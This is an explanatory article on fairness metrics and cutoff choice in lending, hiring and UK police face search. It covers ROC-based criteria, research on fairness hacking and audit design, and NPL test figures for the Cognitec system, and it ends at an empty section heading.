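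However, an area of 0.5 doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. The area is exactly 0.5, yet a cutoff of 1 selects 16% of group a and 31% of group b, while a cutoff of −1 selects 84% and 69%. The curve crosses the diagonal, and the part above it cancels the part below. The average used by Jiang and colleagues would detect the difference here, because gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

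The same construction works for the TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR_b(t) against TPR_a(t) gives the diagonal if the score satisfies equal opportunity at every cutoff, and a second plot compares the FPRs in the same way. Charpentier defines a fairness criterion from the largest vertical distance between each of these curves and the diagonal. These plots also show the half-point shift, which ordinary ROC curves do not. At a cutoff of 1, the TPR plot for the score with this shift has a point at (0.69, 0.50), well below the diagonal.

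### A separate cutoff for each group

If a score fails one of these criteria at a common cutoff, a lender that knows each applicant's group can set separate cutoffs for groups a and b. Each group's point then moves independently along its own curve.

For demographic parity, the lender picks a cutoff for each group so that it selects the same share of both. With the same identical curves and base rates of 50% in group a and 30% in group b, a cutoff of 1 selects 43% of group a. To select the same share of group b, the lender must lower that group's cutoff to about 0.64. Group b then has a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 26%, compared with 69% and 16% in group a. The selection rates are now equal, but the lender has given up equalized odds, which this score satisfied at any common cutoff.

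Separate cutoffs can also serve profit alone, and in this example profit pushes group b's cutoff in the opposite direction. On the ROC graph, combinations of error rates that are equally profitable within a group form a straight line with a slope of

(loss / gain) × (1 − p)/p

The most profitable cutoff is where the highest of these lines just touches the group's curve. A lower base rate makes the lines steeper, so they touch the curve further left, at a stricter cutoff. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the slopes are 1 for group a and 2.33 for group b, and the most profitable cutoffs are 0.75 and 1.31. The lender would then approve 77% of group a's repayers and 57% of group b's.

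Equal opportunity requires cutoffs that give both groups the same TPR, and so the same height on the graph. In the earlier example of a lower curve, where the positives' scores have a mean of 1.5 in group a and 1 in group b, a common cutoff of 1 gives TPRs of 69% and 50%. If the lender lowers group b's cutoff to 0.5, both TPRs are 69%, while the FPR is 16% in group a and 31% in group b. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the selection rates also happen to be within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, so the lender nearly satisfies demographic parity too.

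If the curves have no gaps, each group can reach any TPR, so two fixed cutoffs are always enough for equal opportunity. The lender still has to choose which TPR to use. For each one, it can find the cutoff that each group needs and add up the cost of the resulting errors across the groups. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost of the best solution is a convex function of the TPR, meaning that it has a single valley, so a simple search finds the TPR with the lowest cost.

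### Equalized odds by lottery

In the last example, the curves meet only at the corners, so two fixed cutoffs can satisfy equalized odds only there. The lender can satisfy it at other points by randomizing some decisions.

Suppose it applies a lenient cutoff to a member of group a with probability q, and a strict cutoff otherwise. The group's expected error rates are then weighted averages:

FPR = q × FPR(lenient) + (1 − q) × FPR(strict)

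TPR = q × TPR(lenient) + (1 − q) × TPR(strict)

As q goes from 0 to 1, the group's point moves in a straight line from the point for the strict cutoff to the point for the lenient one. The lender can reach every point in the region between the group's curve and the diagonal by varying the two cutoffs and q. It can satisfy equalized odds at any point where the two groups' regions overlap. The best of these points are on the upper left edge of the overlap, which follows whichever curve is lower.

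In the example, group b's curve is the lower one. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 puts group b at (0.31, 0.69). Group a's curve passes above that point, so the lender has to make its decisions about group a less accurate to match it. One way is to approve everyone in group a who scores above 1.68, refuse everyone below −0.18, and toss a coin for those in between. A single cutoff of −0.18 would give group a an FPR of 57% and a TPR of 95%, while a cutoff of 1.68 would give 5% and 43%. The coin toss averages the two pairs, which gives 31% and 69%, the same as in group b.

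The coin toss decides the outcome for about 52% of group a's applicants. It makes nobody in group b better off than under the equal-opportunity cutoffs, which already gave group b a cutoff of 0.5, but it raises group a's FPR from 16% to 31%. A lender might reasonably ask why it should approve more defaulters in one group to match its mistakes in another. It could approve fewer defaulters by choosing a stricter point on group b's curve, but it would then also approve fewer repayers in both groups.

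Hardt and colleagues defend the requirement because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about the worst-predicted group. Poor predictions for that group limit the results for everyone, so the lender is itself worse off. This argument assumes that the lender can improve its predictions. *Classification* considers the case where it can't, and suggests that this raises questions about whether machine learning is a legitimate tool for the decision at all.

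### The 2016 study of American credit scores

Hardt and colleagues compared these policies on a sample of 301,536 American TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850 and cover four racial groups. The researchers counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their model lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, a figure they took from the common cutoff score of 620.

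| Policy | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everyone, where 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One cutoff per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cutoffs per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One cutoff per group, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

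Ignoring race cost the lender less than 1% of its profit but did not equalize error rates. Under both the race-blind and the maximum profit policies, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did, while under demographic parity they found it easier.

Profit was 7.2% below the maximum under equal opportunity and 19.8% below it under equalized odds. The scores predicted default best for white people, and a lender that only has to equalize TPRs can still use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters. It can't use the extra accuracy under equalized odds, because every group has to share a point below all four curves. The lender therefore becomes more cautious, and people who would have repaid find it slightly harder to get a loan in every group, including the groups the policy is meant to help.

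The profit figures are for a simplified lender, so they are a poor guide to what fairness would cost a real bank. An 18% chance of defaulting on any account corresponded to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. The researchers used the broader measure because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. They also had only summary statistics, so they could adjust the cutoffs but not the score. If a score is already the best possible prediction from the available data, including group membership, these cutoffs give the most profitable equalized odds classifier possible with that data. Otherwise, a lender might lose less profit by retraining its model.

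*Classification* repeats the comparison with data from the same Federal Reserve study but reports a smaller sample of 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome, of whom 133,165 were white and 7,906 Asian. At the chapter's cost ratio of six to one, the maximum profit policy gives Asian applicants twice the TPR of Black applicants, and demographic parity gives Black applicants more than three times the FPR of Asian applicants. The chapter omits profit figures, partly because the cost ratio is arbitrary. The order of the policies is probably more informative than the percentages, at least for this score and these groups.

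Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) also criticised the lottery in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, working out its effect on individuals in the same credit data, with scores rescaled to 0–100. White applicants scoring 25 and 49.5 would each have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant scoring 24.5 would have no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one scoring 25. Black applicants between their group's two cutoffs would have a 97.2% chance. Hispanic applicants would face a single cutoff of 30 instead of a lottery, because their curve was the lowest at the chosen point.

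Small and colleagues propose removing the sudden jumps by letting the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score between the two cutoffs, so that applicants benefit from a higher score. Under their alternatives, the white applicant scoring 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one scoring 25. The groups' error rates remain almost equal, and accuracy changes by less than 0.02 percentage points. Approval is still partly random, so two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different decisions.

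Each of these solutions applies to one operating point. If the cost of a default changes, the lender has to calculate new cutoffs and probabilities, unless it adjusts the score itself so that many cutoffs are fair.

### Legal limits on separate cutoffs

Separate cutoffs and group lotteries both require the lender to treat applicants differently because of their group. In the United States, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law permits or requires it. A lender that copied the 2016 study's equal opportunity policy, with a separate cutoff for each racial group, would ordinarily break this rule.

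A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders may also favor those applicants, so a lower cutoff for them appears to be lawful. Another exception covers special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups or meet special social needs, but a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 narrowed it sharply. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, the rule leaves for-profit lenders practically unable to offer such programs.

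The same rule gave lenders less legal reason to measure selection gaps. Regulation B previously indicated that lenders could be liable for neutral practices with discriminatory effects, such as a common cutoff that excluded far more of one group. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for no such liability, and the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. The regulation still prohibits lenders from designing or applying neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people because of it.

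## How the choice of one cutoff can hide a disparity

A lender with an unfair score can still report equal treatment by finding a cutoff at which the two groups' results are close and publishing only the results for that cutoff.

Every score has cutoffs with no TPR gap, because the gap is zero when the lender approves everyone or no one. Between those extremes, one group may have the higher TPR throughout, as happens when the other group's scores are simply half a point lower. But if group a has the higher TPR at some cutoffs and group b at others, the gap must cross zero somewhere between them, or jump over it if the score takes only a few values. A lender that picks its cutoff after seeing the data can therefore often report parity at a cutoff that looks ordinary.

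### Two groups with unequal spread

Suppose the positives' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. The negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the FPRs are equal at every cutoff. The TPRs are not:

| Cutoff | TPR, a | TPR, b | TPR gap in points | Lower TPR ÷ higher TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
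| −2 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 6.5 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | −15.0 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% | −13.6 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6.7% | −6.5 | 0.02 |

With a cutoff of 1, a lender would approve half of the repayers and 16% of the defaulters in each group. If half of each group are repayers, it would approve 33% of each group overall. The lender could then truthfully report that its decisions satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity.

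At a cutoff of 0, however, group b's repayers are 15 percentage points less likely than group a's to get a loan, and at a cutoff of 2 they are 15 points more likely. The gap is widest, at 16.1 points, at cutoffs of about −0.36 and 2.36. An auditor who tolerated a gap of up to 5 points would pass the score at any cutoff between 0.74 and 1.26. The auditor would also pass it above 4.28, where the lender refuses almost everyone, or below −2.28, where the lender approves almost everyone.

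### Difference, ratio and the four-fifths rule

When the cutoff rises from 2 to 4, the difference between the two groups' TPRs shrinks from 15 points to 6.5, while their ratio falls from 0.51 to 0.02. At a cutoff of 4, the lender approves about one in 15 of group b's repayers and one in 740 of group a's. The lender would appear fairer than before if it published only the difference, and far less fair if it published only the ratio. The difference is how many more repayers per hundred get a loan in one group than in the other. The ratio compares a repayer's chances in the two groups, and it can become extreme when hardly anyone in either group gets a loan.

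Ratios also depend on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. The gap is 15 points at cutoffs of both 0 and 2, but the ratio of approval rates is 0.82 at 0 and 0.51 at 2. If the lender counts the repayers it refuses, the ratio is 0.51 at 0 and 0.82 at 2. At a cutoff of 0, for example, it refuses 16% of group a's repayers and 31% of group b's.

In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, Bansal (2025) simulated a lender's decisions on synthetic data with two racial groups. Under the baseline model, one group's approval rate was 0.078 times the other's, although the rates differed by just 8.2 percentage points. These figures imply approval rates of about 0.7% and 8.9%.

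The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It says that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's selection rate. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) contrasts this with the usual measure of demographic parity, which is the difference between the same two rates. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) suggests extending the four-fifths standard to other measures of a model's performance for each group.

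The rule is easier to pass at low cutoffs than at high ones. If half of each group in the example are repayers, the lender passes at every cutoff below about 1.5, including 0, where group b's repayers are 15 points behind. The ratio of selection rates is 0.55 at a cutoff of 2 and 0.15 at 3. A lender that failed at 2 could pass by lowering the cutoff to 1.4, where the ratio is 0.85, without changing anyone's score.

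Researchers disagree about the four-fifths rule's legal standing. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States and uses a ratio of 0.80 as its pass mark, while also measuring differences in selection rates and TPRs. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to equating the rule with disparate impact and warn that popular fairness software makes this mistake. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) supports their objection, reporting that courts have treated the ratio as a rule of thumb and that, under the EEOC's guidelines, a smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant. A ratio of 0.81 therefore does not guarantee legality, and a ratio of 0.79 may be due to chance if the sample is small.

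### Auditing at the crossing point

A lender that audits the example score at a cutoff of 1 correctly finds equal approval rates for repayers in the two groups, and if it also lends at that cutoff, those rates describe its actual decisions. The audit misleads people only if they conclude that the score treats the groups alike in general. At a cutoff of 1.5, the lender would approve 31% of group a's repayers and 40% of group b's, and a rise in the cost of defaults could easily justify raising the cutoff that far.

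Outsiders would struggle to spot the problem because a cutoff that approves a third of applicants looks unremarkable. In this example, the FPRs are also equal at that cutoff, but a lender that reported only equal opportunity would appear fair even if the FPRs were far apart.

### Moving to an extreme cutoff

At a very strict or very lenient cutoff, the lender treats nearly everyone alike, so differences in rates have to be small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows this with models trained to reduce TPR gaps between small groups. The researchers retrained their model for each cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured only the part of each gap that sampling noise could not explain. On COMPAS, a set of American court records that researchers use to predict reoffending, the model put almost everyone in the same class at cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.2, so its accuracy was 50.0% and the measured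 disparity was trivially low. The researchers excluded such cutoffs from the useful range, but someone who saw only the fairness figure might consider them the best.

In face recognition, a strict cutoff can make false positive rates look equal across groups while false negative rates diverge. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested the FaceNet program on a standard collection of photographs, divided into four groups by the first letter of each person's name. As the cutoff rose, the gap between the highest and lowest group false positive rates approached zero, while the same gap in false negative rates approached one.

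The size of that second difference is doubtful. A value of one would mean that the program missed every genuine match in one group and none in another, which would be strange for groups based on initials. Alsayed's own summary table also lists the difference in false negative rates as low and fairly stable. Since the groups are not demographic, the experiment is not evidence of racial or sexual bias. The fall in the FPR difference is expected, though, because a strict enough cutoff eliminates false matches in every group, which closes any gap between them. The program may still miss genuine matches at different rates at that cutoff. At a still stricter cutoff it would miss all of them, and that gap would close too.

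A strict cutoff can look attractive even to someone who isn't trying to hide a disparity. In a lending simulation, Bansal found the best trade-offs between profit and fairness at a cutoff of around 0.98, but warns that so strict a cutoff would sharply reduce access to credit. A small approval gap is easier to achieve when few people in either group get a loan, and those refused may include many who would have repaid. A lender that adopted this cutoff would need to publish its overall approval rate alongside the gap.

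### Auditing at one cutoff and deploying at another

A software company may test its score at a default cutoff, often 0.5, and sell it to customers who use other cutoffs. If an employer using the example score contacted only people above 3, group b's positives would be seven times as likely to be contacted as group a's. An audit at a cutoff of 1 would not show this disparity. Police forces change cutoffs too, as with the face search system in the next section.

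Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, point out that public programmes can often afford to help only the neediest 10% or 25% of people, and that fairness evaluations typically ignore this limit. They trained models on US census data to predict who had public health insurance, and varied nine design decisions to produce 61,440 versions. One decision was the cutoff, which they set either at 0.5 or at a level that put the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% of people in the "no coverage" class. They measured fairness by the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, taken between whichever racial groups were furthest apart.

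That measure ranged from 0 to 1 across the versions. The choice of cutoff alone accounted for 8% of its variance, and the interaction between the cutoff and how the researchers split the data for training and testing accounted for another 31%. The 10% cutoff gave the worst average disparity when they kept the share of insured people the same in both parts of the data, but the best under every other split. An auditor therefore can't assume that a stricter cutoff will widen or narrow a gap, and has to calculate the gap at the cutoff in use.

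The extreme values need some caution because the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the training data, so a few people can push a gap to 1. The ranking of the design decisions comes from one prediction task, and Simson and colleagues do not claim that it would hold elsewhere.

### Choosing the cutoff and the measure together

A lender with nine possible cutoffs and three fairness measures has 27 results to choose from. For the example score, the FPR gap is zero at every cutoff, so the lender can always report a flattering result. It could also report that the score passes the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 0, then switch to the difference in TPRs at a cutoff of 4.

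Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this sort of selection with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. They describe two forms of fairness hacking. In one, an analyst keeps the same measure but adds or drops characteristics, such as age or sex, until it gives the desired result. In the other, the analyst tries many measures and reports only one that gives that result. A free choice of cutoff makes both easier, because every combination of group and measure then has a range of results.

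Even when the cutoff is fixed, other choices can change how fair a model appears. In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues left each model and its cutoff unchanged and evaluated it in 28 ways. Some evaluations, for example, merged all minority groups into one or used only test data from San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness measure varied by at least 0.9 on its scale from 0 to 1. To prevent gaming, an auditor therefore has to specify the groups, the test population and the measure as well as the cutoff.

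### Telling gaming from an honest choice

An organisation that sets its cutoff purely by cost or capacity may, by chance, choose one where the gap between groups is small. The effect on people is the same whether or not the organisation meant to hide the disparity, but its intent affects how much its next report should be trusted.

An auditor can check whether the chosen cutoff follows from the stated costs. If the score is a true probability of repayment, the break-even rule gives a cutoff of 0.98 only when a default costs the lender 49 times as much as a repaid loan earns. In Bansal's standard scenario, the lender earns 10% interest and loses 70% of the loan on a default, so the ratio is 7 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.875. A real lender with those costs would have to explain why it used 0.98. For a decision with limited capacity, an auditor can compare the number of people selected with the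 number of places.

Someone who set the cutoff before seeing results by group could have made the gap look small only by luck.

Comparing models at different cutoffs can mislead even when nobody intends it to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares methods for reducing bias. One method adjusted its cutoffs to improve balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, while the others kept their default cutoffs. The adjusted method seemed to lower accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 percentage points, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Much of the apparent harm came from the different cutoffs and the use of ordinary accuracy to measure it.

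Black and colleagues use the term "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, whether deliberately or not. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten random divisions into training and test data. Logistic regression had the largest average difference in selection rates between men and women, 20.1 percentage points, compared with about 9 to 11 for the other models. Yet in its best division the difference was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. Without changing the cutoff, a careless analyst who ran the test once could have picked the worst model by accident, and a dishonest one could have run it ten times and reported the best result.

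### New York City's fixed cutoff

New York City removed the choice of cutoff from bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules for these audits that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

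If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. For tools that give scores, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires a "scoring rate", the share of each category scoring above the whole sample's median. The auditor divides each category's rate by the highest category's rate to get an "impact ratio", and does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. In the notice's example of a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The rules require employers to publish the ratios but set no minimum.

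The median has advantages as a cutoff. About half of the candidates score above it, so an employer can't produce a small gap by testing at a level where almost everyone passes or fails. The employer also can't search for a crossing point. The auditor needs only scores and group membership, so the employer doesn't have to wait to see who performs well in the job.

But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose an employer uses the example score for hiring, the two groups are the same size, and half of each group would do the job well. The median score is then about 0.43, and 53% of group a and 47% of group b score above it, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the cutoff is about 2.24, which selects 6% of group a and 14% of group b, for a ratio of 0.43. The audit would show group b at a slight disadvantage, even though members of group a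 have less than half of group b's chance of an interview.

The scoring rate also ignores outcomes, so it can't show whether equally good candidates have the same chance. The median depends on who is in the sample, and applicants elsewhere may have quite different scores from the employer's own. An employer may still rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the audit may use test data instead, provided that the published summary explains how the data were produced.

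One person's score can also change the impact ratio sharply when a category is small. The notice's example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom are above the median, giving them an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the category's size and scoring rate.

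### Reporting rules and their limits

The simplest defence is to fix the cutoff before anyone sees results by group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends taking it from a cost calculation or a regulation, or choosing it on separate validation data if neither exists, and never adjusting it on the test data. Black and colleagues propose that companies register their planned fairness tests in advance and keep a record of every analysis they run. Registration works only if the company can't run the tests beforehand, so an outsider needs to control the test data, or at least when the company gets access to it. Registration also doesn't make the cutoff representative. A lender could honestly register a cutoff of 1 for the example score and miss the gap at 2.

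An auditor can cover that possibility by reporting the worst gap over a stated range:

worst gap = the largest value of |TPR_a(t) − TPR_b(t)| for t between t₁ and t₂

For the example score, the worst gap is 15 points over the range from 0 to 2, but only 4.9 points from 0.75 to 1.25. The range therefore needs to be justified, for example by the cutoffs that existing customers use or by the lowest and highest plausible costs of a default. Too wide a range could lead to a score being rejected for its results at cutoffs that nobody would adopt. This is a particular risk with ratios, which can approach zero when hardly anyone in either group is above the cutoff.

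The worst gap also tends to be too high in small samples, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. If each group has 100 positives and their scores come from exactly the same distribution, the largest TPR gap over all cutoffs will still average about 12 percentage points. Confidence intervals that account for the search over cutoffs help, but they make it harder to establish that a real gap exists. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a true 15-point gap was statistically detectable in about 9% of runs when the group had five positives and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with no detectable gap as unresolved rather than as fairly treated.

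The usual remedy for p-hacking can make a disparity easier to hide. Meding and Hagendorff discuss the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With nine cutoffs and an overall level of 5%, each cutoff would have to meet a level of about 0.56%. This protects a company from false accusations, but Meding and Hagendorff note that a company may want a non-significant result, and a stricter level makes one easier to get.

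Publishing the whole gap plot, with the TPR gap and FPR gap at each cutoff, makes it harder to report selectively than publishing any single figure. Readers can look up their own cutoff and see whether nearby cutoffs have much larger gaps. Comparing AUCs is no substitute, because two groups can have equal AUCs and still have a gap at the cutoff in use. The plot should also show confidence bands and the number of people in each group above each cutoff, so that readers don't mistake a near-zero gap at an extreme cutoff for equal treatment. Even then, it describes only one test population. Simson and colleagues go further and recommend publishing the results of every evaluation, including those that use different groupings and subsets.

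Regulators could also run tests themselves. Black and colleagues suggest applying a company's model to a hypothetical population the company has not seen, much as bank regulators test banks against undisclosed scenarios. A company can't tune its cutoff to data it doesn't have. But repeated testing might reveal what the hidden data are like, so the regulator would have to replace them regularly.

An organisation should repeat the audit when it changes the cutoff. Local Law 144 requires a new audit each year, but its rules don't separately require one when the cutoff changes. For a tool that produces scores, repeating the law's calculation on the same data would give the same result, because it uses the median score, not the employer's cutoff.

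A classifier also needs a new audit when it is used on a new population. In another of Black and colleagues' experiments, a logistic regression model's selection rates for men and women differed by 8.7 points in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and by 30.6 points in a more rural part of the region. Selection rates are available as soon as the organisation makes its decisions, but TPRs and FPRs may take much longer. For example, a lender that defines default over two years would have to wait that long to learn how a new cutoff had affected people who would repay.

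## A police face search system at two cutoffs

In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British police forces, raised the cutoff of a national face search system to reduce a disparity in false matches. It reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had tested the software, and its figures show how the disparity changes with the cutoff.

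### Searching 19 million photographs

The Police National Database includes about 19 million photographs that police took of people they detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, can search these photographs using software from Cognitec. Police make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test.

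The software compares the officer's picture, known as the probe, with the photographs in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns a list of the best-scoring photographs that pass the cutoff. Without a cutoff, every search would return somebody, even if the suspect had never been arrested.

In the face recognition studies described earlier, each pair of photographs was a separate case. Here the case is the whole search. A search is positive if the person in the probe also has a photograph in the database, and negative if not. Two rates take the place of the TPR and the FPR:

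- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of positive searches that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of negative searches that return anybody at all.

The FPIR depends on the size of the database as well as the cutoff, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If a comparison with a stranger passes the cutoff with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a database of N photographs gives

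FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When the result is small, it is roughly N × f. A test of another system, made by NEC, fits this pattern. Computer Weekly reported that the system would falsely match one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. Each was photographed in the style of a custody picture, with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and nearly all also took selfies. The laboratory placed photographs of the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each sex within each of the three ethnic groups.

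It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose own photograph it had left out. With no cutoff, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 positive searches, so the software was very good at ranking faces in every group. Differences appeared once the laboratory applied a cutoff:

| Cutoff | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black | TPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, white |
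|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) correctly gave the false positive rates as 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5% "at a lower setting", which was 0.8. The article's figures of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men are also correct and come from the same cutoff. The 5.5% rate for Black people therefore combines very different rates for women and men. The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

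At 0.85, the differences in FPIR were too small for the laboratory to call them statistically significant. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the groups' TPIRs differed. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. These differences were significant, though the one between white and Black volunteers was only modestly so (p = 0.033). For Black men the rate was 83%. At 0.8, the three groups' TPIRs were within a percentage point of each other. The laboratory tested significance only where it expected a difference, at 0.8 for false positives and 0.9 for true positives, so no single cutoff has a significance test for both errors.

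Some of the ratios are much less certain than the existence of the gap. Wilding and Boffey wrote in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio compares 9.9% with a rounded 0.1%. The rate of 0.04% for all white people has a standard error of 0.04%, as we would expect if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive. One more such volunteer would roughly double that rate and halve the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate. At a cutoff of 0.7, where false positives were common in every group, the Black rate was about 4.4 times the white rate, but the difference was 39 percentage points, compared with 5.5 at the other cutoff.

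### Reading the table as ROC curves

Black volunteers at a cutoff of 0.85 had a higher FPIR than white volunteers at 0.8 (0.6% against 0.04%) and a lower TPIR (96.8% against 98.7%). So at strict cutoffs, the software distinguished people in the database from strangers less well for Black volunteers, and their ROC curve is lower there.

The Asian volunteers' curve is, if anything, higher than the white volunteers'. At a cutoff of 0.85, the software found 99.2% of Asian volunteers with an FPIR of 0.2%. For white volunteers, the cutoff had to be lowered to 0.75 to reach 99.1%, with an FPIR of 2.4%. But at a common cutoff of 0.8, the Asian FPIR was about 100 times the white one. Most of that disparity seems to come from the upward shift in scores, which an ordinary ROC plot doesn't show. This reading is rough because the differences in TPIR are small enough to be partly chance, but it suggests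 that the two disparities have different causes.

### Who appears on the list

The table groups searches by the person in the probe, but a false match mainly affects the person in the database whom the software wrongly lists as a possible suspect. Most of these candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top candidate, at a cutoff of 0.7, in searches for people who were not in the database. It assumed that the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the false top candidates. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests but would be 29% of the false top candidates. The estimated shares of false top candidates apply to the test database, which had equal numbers from each group. The police database presumably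 does not.

Raising the cutoff reduces the number of false candidates in every group, but those who remain come disproportionately from the groups with the highest scores. With no cutoff, Black women would make up 4% of the false top candidates for the same mix of probes.

### Up in one month, down the next

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's test. Wilding and Boffey report that tests in 2022, the year after Cognitec's algorithm was updated, found more false positives among women than men, and performance that varied by race. The tests also found seven times as many correct matches as before.

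The laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher cutoff, which made the bias much smaller, according to its documents. The share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a result to 3,500. Forces objected, and the NPCC reversed the order the month after issuing it. The documents record a complaint that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

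Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025.

Wilding and Boffey report neither cutoff, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell them which one police were using. But the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of positive searches "at the operational setting used by police". The laboratory measured an overall TPIR of 97.4% at 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. The operational cutoff is therefore probably about 0.8 or lower, in the range where the differences in false positives were significant.

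The software showed no significant racial bias in its false positives at a cutoff of 0.85, but it did at 0.8. Police returned to the lower cutoff to increase yield. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone chose a cutoff to pass an audit, and an official who wanted the false positive results to look good would have kept the higher one.

### Were the lost leads any good?

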